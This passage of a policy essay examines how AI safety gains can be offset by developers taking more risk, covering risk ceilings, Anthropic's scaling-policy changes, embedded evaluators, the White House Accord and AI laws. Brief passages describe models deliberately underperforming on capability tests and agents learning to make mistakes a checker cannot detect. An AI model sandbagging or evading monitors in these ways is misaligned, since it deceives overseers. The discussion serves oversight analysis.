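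The total risk under the ceiling is surprisingly high. In the main scenario, the developer reaches the ceiling after about 13 months and stays there, adding a risk of nearly 5 percent each month. Over 30 months, the ceiling guarantees only a total risk of at most 77 percent, which is slightly higher than the risk of going at full speed. A limit on total risk over the whole period would avoid this problem.

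(To keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, Gan assumes less dangerous models in the rows with less productive research. If the models are equally dangerous in every case, halving the productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The ceiling then reduces it to 88.1 percent, at the cost of almost 33 months of delay.)

A developer can obey the same ceiling much more safely by putting all its computing power into safety research for the first year and then following the full-speed schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so keeping to the schedule takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. In the main scenario, this lowers the risk from 64.5 percent to 2 percent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and a company has strong commercial reasons to do only the minimum needed to comply. Most of the safety in this model comes from staying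 further below the ceiling than compliance requires.

Limits on speed can also increase risk. If safety research produced no knowledge, the fixed shares would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models. Making companies do their AI research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

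Gan also tried a version with direct spillover, in which a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advanced capabilities. In that version, a year-long pause that moved capabilities researchers' computing power to safety reduced the risk by 48.7 points, compared with 54.8 without spillover.

A rule can also protect a safety gain without delaying any capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking the extra computing power for safety from customers and leaving capability research unchanged. Every capability arrives on its original date, and the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period. This works because the developer in the model has to keep to its original schedule. A real company that became safer this way might try to speed up, so it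 would still need a limit on capability research.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In practice, developers may not keep rules like these when they become inconvenient. Anthropic published the first developer framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter protections. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. When it announced the policy, Anthropic described solving safety problems as "a way to unlock further scaling".

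The promise was a conditional commitment that worked much like a risk threshold. It gave the company a strong reason to do safety research because the reward was a more capable model. Offsetting was therefore part of the design, though the protections were supposed to keep the stronger model's risk acceptable.

The policy seems to have spurred safety work. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credited it with making the company develop the classifiers it first used with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But there is no public sign that the promise ever caused a pause, and Anthropic changed some of the requirements over time.

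Some of these changes were small. In the first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also admitted that some tests were not designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. In its record of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) judges that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Other changes mattered more. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter protections for Opus 4, Anthropic decided that its security standard for such models no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that crossing it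 was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It puts many of the most demanding protections among the industry recommendations and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

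Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its thresholds had also proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the protections planned for later models looked impossible for a single company to put in place.

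GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Conditional commitments generally have this weakness, because the people who decide whether the condition has been met are often the ones the commitment would burden.

Critics mostly accepted that the old promise was unworkable, but many thought breaking it had done damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the promise, some when deciding whether to support or work for Anthropic, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Mowshowitz still thinks it was better for Anthropic to announce the change in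 advance than to break the promise quietly later.

GovAI's initial reaction was also negative. A real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not have the same effect. GovAI became more positive after studying the new policy's public risk reports, which also cover some internal models, though Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

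The change also has a less-discussed effect on offsetting. Under the old policy, an AI system's benefits were not supposed to change the acceptable level of risk. Now Anthropic has to explain in each risk report why the benefits justify the risks. A more useful system can therefore justify a higher risk, as it can for the developer in Trammell's model. Anthropic may always have reasoned this way in practice, but it no longer has a written rule against it.

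### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of these commitments can require a delay under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

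The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to.

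Neither covers what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It added this assurance in version 3.1, after readers asked about the wording, and described it as clarifying what had always been true.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its required safeguards only if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

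Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. The original policy was stricter. It let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an extreme emergency, and it ruled out using the dangers of other companies' language models as an excuse for its own. Over three years, Anthropic went from almost ignoring its rivals to keeping its safeguards unless rivals were reckless, and then to promising the strictest measures only if rivals were careful or far behind. As Mowshowitz points out, it is now willing to cross dangerous thresholds before anyone else does.

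In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may both prefer pacing to racing, yet neither gains by slowing down alone. Conditional promises make sense here because they remove the fear of being the only one to slow down. But if two companies each promise to install a costly safeguard when the other does, neither breaks its promise if neither installs it, so one still has to move first or both have to agree on a date.

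Conditional promises also depend on knowing what rivals are doing, which secrecy can prevent. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and would cost it no more, though not necessarily to delay a release in the meantime. If the competitor keeps the safeguard secret, Anthropic will never have the evidence that triggers this promise. Withholding a safety method can therefore stop it from spreading even to a company that has promised to try to match it.

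None of these commitments limits capability directly. Even the strictest ends once Anthropic can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, and a breakthrough in safety research would help it make that argument. Ending the commitment may be reasonable if the argument is correct, but it still allows offsetting.

These frameworks would be easier to judge if companies stated how much risk they would accept. In an assessment of the published frameworks, every developer scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. A threshold helps only if it is stricter than what the company would have chosen anyway. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether it is, and the company can change its tolerance without anyone noticing.

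### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a cap. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and no developer could pass a limit without showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

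This kind of conditional commitment combines a capability limit with a risk threshold. In the worked example, suppose the agreed limits are C = 1 and C = 2, and a developer may move from the first to the second only if P would still be at least 0.61. If a safety method raises S from 2 to 3, the developer must stay at C = 1, and P rises from 0.61 to 0.72. If S reaches 4, the developer may move to C = 2, which would return P to 0.61. Small safety gains therefore last until they add up to enough to permit the next step. How much of the gain lasts in the long run depends on how far apart the limits are and whether developers have to show more safety at each one.

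An agreement like this needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which Fu and colleagues used to test H3. A few days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it as the limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because that can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its text prediction. A developer at the limit could then keep building more dangerous systems while its score stayed the same.

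The AI Futures Project would instead use an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and keep some of the tests private. Companies might still train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks assessors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do. They could also have AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both checks require far more access to a company's models and records than outsiders have usually had.

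## Outside control of development and release

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. A developer might find it harder to offset a safety gain by taking more risk if someone who earns nothing from the release controlled part of the decision. How much harder would depend on that person's powers.

The executives in the first section believed a new agent's yearly risk was 1.2 in 1,000 when it was really 3, compared with 2 for the agent it would replace. An inspector who can see the company's records could correct that mistake, which is enough if the executives never meant to accept 3 but changes nothing if they are happy with it. An inspector who can also publish could tell customers, employees and legislators, who might object. An inspector with the power to delay the release could hold the agent back for three months while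 other people look for failures that the checker misses. But the inspector would need the power to forbid the release in order to keep the risk at 2 permanently against the executives' wishes.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, without waiting for rivals to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, desks in its offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees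 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to alignment colleagues, and compares them to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may tell the public that Anthropic had something removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

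This kind of access can reveal what a company's public statements obscure. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

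METR had more power to see evidence than to publish it. It could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed overall. Other experts might have helped interpret it, but they can't see it.

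In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The October terms partly address the complaint, since a company that wanted only a friendly reviewer would be unlikely to give up its veto. They don't address the point about authority, because METR cannot stop a release.

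OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI still decides whether to release its models.

None of these arrangements stops developers from moving faster when safeguards improve. An evaluator who finds that a safeguard is weaker than the company believed may make the company more careful. But an honest evaluator will also confirm that a good safeguard works, and people will trust this more than the company's own word. A developer that wants to release a stronger system can then justify it more easily.

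### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The other four were Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the two-page text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

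1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
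4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the issues they identify.

The wording of the third layer matters for offsetting. An auditor could confirm that the step checker runs on every task and flags what its makers say it flags, but doesn't have to judge whether the company should then release a more dangerous agent. A company with excellent controls and a very high risk tolerance could therefore pass. The board committee has more power over the company than any outside auditor, but its job under the accord is to see that problems get fixed, and none of the four layers defines how much risk is acceptable.

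The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

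It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. A company whose safeguards improve can release sooner and still comply fully. The audits could still help by catching safeguards that don't work, which make offsetting most dangerous.

An executive order from June also sets up a voluntary review, in which the federal government can examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A required wait of fixed length would delay releases even from a company with excellent safeguards, but developers can decline this review.

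### Laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders more power than any American law. Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, require developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

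The Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Under a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if it meets them. These criteria are a risk threshold that the company sets for itself, so a better safeguard permits a faster release. The Commission can challenge criteria it finds too lax, which makes the arrangement stricter than a purely private policy, but the code doesn't require it to keep a developer at its old pace once the risk has fallen.

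California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report when they release a new model. They also have to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which outsiders otherwise rarely hear about. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. But the law sets no maximum risk, and a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore allow a change like Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause.

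New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Even the ban would have restricted developers less as safeguards improved, since a safer model is less likely to create an unreasonable risk.

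Both state laws may also face federal opposition. In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws (Wilson Center, *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026).

### Proposals that could hold the pace

Three proposals in Congress go further, though none has passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

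Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on what the regulator considers dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the regulator approves any model below a certain level of risk, a new safeguard gets a model approved sooner. Approval at release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model the company already uses internally.

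The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the dangerous valley example from the section on competing developers, a developer with 10 to gain and 90 to lose would accept any risk below 10 percent, while society would accept only 1 percent. If the developer also has to pay damages of L after a catastrophe, it will release the system only when the risk is below

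10/(100 + L).

Damages of 900 lower this to 1 percent, which matches society's tolerance. The developer would still offset a safety gain, but only up to a level of risk that other people also accept. But a company can't pay more than it has. If it would go bankrupt after paying 400, it will accept a risk of 2 percent, and in the worst catastrophes nobody would be left to sue.

A different part of the SAFE AI Act comes closer to a speed limit. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and these could stay in place however good the safeguards became. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and in the AI Futures Project's worked example, a takeoff at full speed would be over by then.

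Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that combines the two kinds of rule. Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block risky training would all permit more as safeguards improve. The legislation would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one, which would limit the pace for a while regardless of progress on safety.

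How much time it adds depends on how useful the new model is. During a wait of w days, the company's researchers have to use the older model. If they work at a fraction s of the speed they would reach with the new one, the next model arrives

w × (1 − s)

days later than it would have. With a wait of 90 days and researchers who are half as fast, that is 45 days. If the older model is nearly as good and they reach 80 percent of the speed, it is only 18 days, and if they reach 20 percent, it is 72. The wait therefore slows companies most when AI is speeding up research most. The quality of the safeguards doesn't appear in the formula, so a breakthrough like the step checker wouldn't shorten the delay.

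A company could try to avoid the wait by building a series of models, each falling just short of what counts as much stronger than the last. The wait applies to building the next model, so a safer model could still reach customers sooner. Amodei opposes a general pause.

| Arrangement | Strongest power it gives outsiders | What happens if safeguards improve |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | To publish, with redactions | The company can release sooner |
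| OpenAI's embedded assessors | To publish, with redactions and possible delays | The company can release sooner |
| White House Accord | To see | The company can release sooner |
| June executive order | To see, if the developer agrees | The company can release sooner |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | To forbid | The company can release sooner if it meets its own criteria |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | To see, and to fine for violations | The company can release sooner |
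| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | To forbid | Depends on the regulator, but probably sooner |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | To forbid | Approval probably comes sooner |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | To forbid, and to limit speed | The pace holds if the government sets a limit on growth |
| Amodei's plan (proposed) | To forbid, with a fixed wait | The wait holds, but the other rules loosen |

### Capture, expertise and rivals

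David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He was accusing leading companies of asking for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The accusation has some merit, because a $20 million assessment would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, but half at one that brings in $40 million. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does by applying its heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue. That helps new companies but not a small developer whose model is as dangerous as the leaders'.

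Regulators can also come to think like the companies they supervise, especially if they work in the same offices. Bank regulators rotate their resident examiners partly for this reason. A government evaluator with a legal right of entry would at least not depend on the company's goodwill for continued access.

A lack of expertise may be a more serious weakness. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Governments have trouble matching the pay of AI companies, so they may have to rely on outside specialists. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, provides for audits by independent verification organisations alongside a federal standards centre. But METR, which probably has as much relevant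 expertise as any outside group, still had significant uncertainty after reviewing Anthropic's internal evidence. A less skilled regulator with the power to forbid development or release would have to make harder decisions on the same evidence. A fixed wait or a limit on computing power requires less expertise to enforce.

An American rule doesn't bind Chinese developers, and an agreement with China looks unlikely soon because Trump rejected calls to work with the country on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). If the American lead is about a year, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and Amodei's wait shortens it by 45 days per generation of models, the lead would last for about eight generations, provided that Chinese developers keep their present speed. American developers could therefore slow down for a while, but not indefinitely. It is uncertain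 how long they could do so, because nobody knows how long a generation will last once AI does most of the research.

Antitrust law creates a different difficulty. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law is more of a problem for voluntary pacing than for legislation, because companies could obey a limit set by Congress without having to agree on one among themselves.

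### When the regulator is reassured

Safety research can make regulators, as well as executives, more willing to accept a release. A regulator who hears that the step checker cuts accidents by three quarters has less reason to keep the stronger agent off the market, and the company, its customers and perhaps the president will be asking why it is still being held back. Newsday reports that Trump had postponed signing the June order less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge. A government already under that pressure may use good news about safety to justify shorter reviews.

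If an outside regulator makes the decision, offsetting can still occur, but it depends on the regulator's risk tolerance instead of the developer's. This is an improvement only if the regulator gives more weight to the people who would be harmed. That seems likely on average, because a regulator doesn't get the revenue, but it may also want its own country to stay ahead.

A partial remedy is to set the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows which safeguards will work, and to have the assessors only estimate the risk. Aviation authorities did this when they halved the distance between aircraft. With the limit already set, a developer has no reason to lobby the assessors for a higher one, but it still has an incentive to persuade them that its system is within the limit. If the limit is on capability or speed, the developer will instead press the legislators who decide whether to keep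 it.

### What an overseer needs to know

Withholding safety research can make it harder for outsiders to control development and release. If the nonprofit tells nobody about the step checker, a regulator can't require companies to install it. If the company has the checker but keeps it from the regulator, the regulator can't tell whether the company's low risk estimate is justified.

Summary figures aren't always enough. Suppose the company reports that the checker flagged only 1 task in 1,000 this year, down from 10 last year. The agent may be making fewer mistakes. But if engineers also used the checker to train the agent, it may have learned to make mistakes that the checker can't detect. To tell which happened, an overseer has to know how the checker works and how the company trained the agent, which are details that a rival's capabilities team would also want.

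Some rules require less of this information than others. An overseer can apply a risk threshold only if it knows about both the system's capabilities and its safeguards. An inspector enforcing a cap on capability or a fixed waiting period needs to know how capable the models are and when the company started using them, but not how any safeguard is designed. A government that adopted a cap could therefore let a nonprofit keep much of its safety research secret, at least until somebody had to decide whether to raise the cap.

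For other rules, confidential disclosure can reduce the conflict. The developer shows the overseer everything relevant, the overseer publishes its conclusions, and rivals don't see the technical details. METR worked this way before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where this private evidence affected its conclusions. The law can support similar arrangements, as SB 53 does by letting a company black out trade secrets in what it publishes if it describes and justifies the omissions and keeps the full text for five years.

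The November assessment shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of selective secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". MIRI made the same direct spillover argument in 2018, and it may well be right. Because the secrecy didn't extend to METR, outsiders could still examine the evidence and report a conclusion. But everyone else has to trust six people's reading of ambiguous material, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

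Each additional reader could also leak the research. By Conjecture's arithmetic, if everyone is 99 percent reliable, adding six evaluators to 30 employees lowers the chance that nobody leaks from 74 to 70 percent. That seems a small added risk for a working check on the company. A second team of six could catch the first team's errors and would lower the chance only to about 66 percent.

Redactions could also expire, because rivals may learn the same things within months through their own research or new hires. A regulator could require developers to publish the evidence behind each assessment after perhaps a year, unless they can show that the details are still dangerous. That would be too late for the public to influence the model's release, but other researchers could check whether the evaluators had read the evidence correctly, and the regulator would know how far to trust those evaluators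 on the next release.
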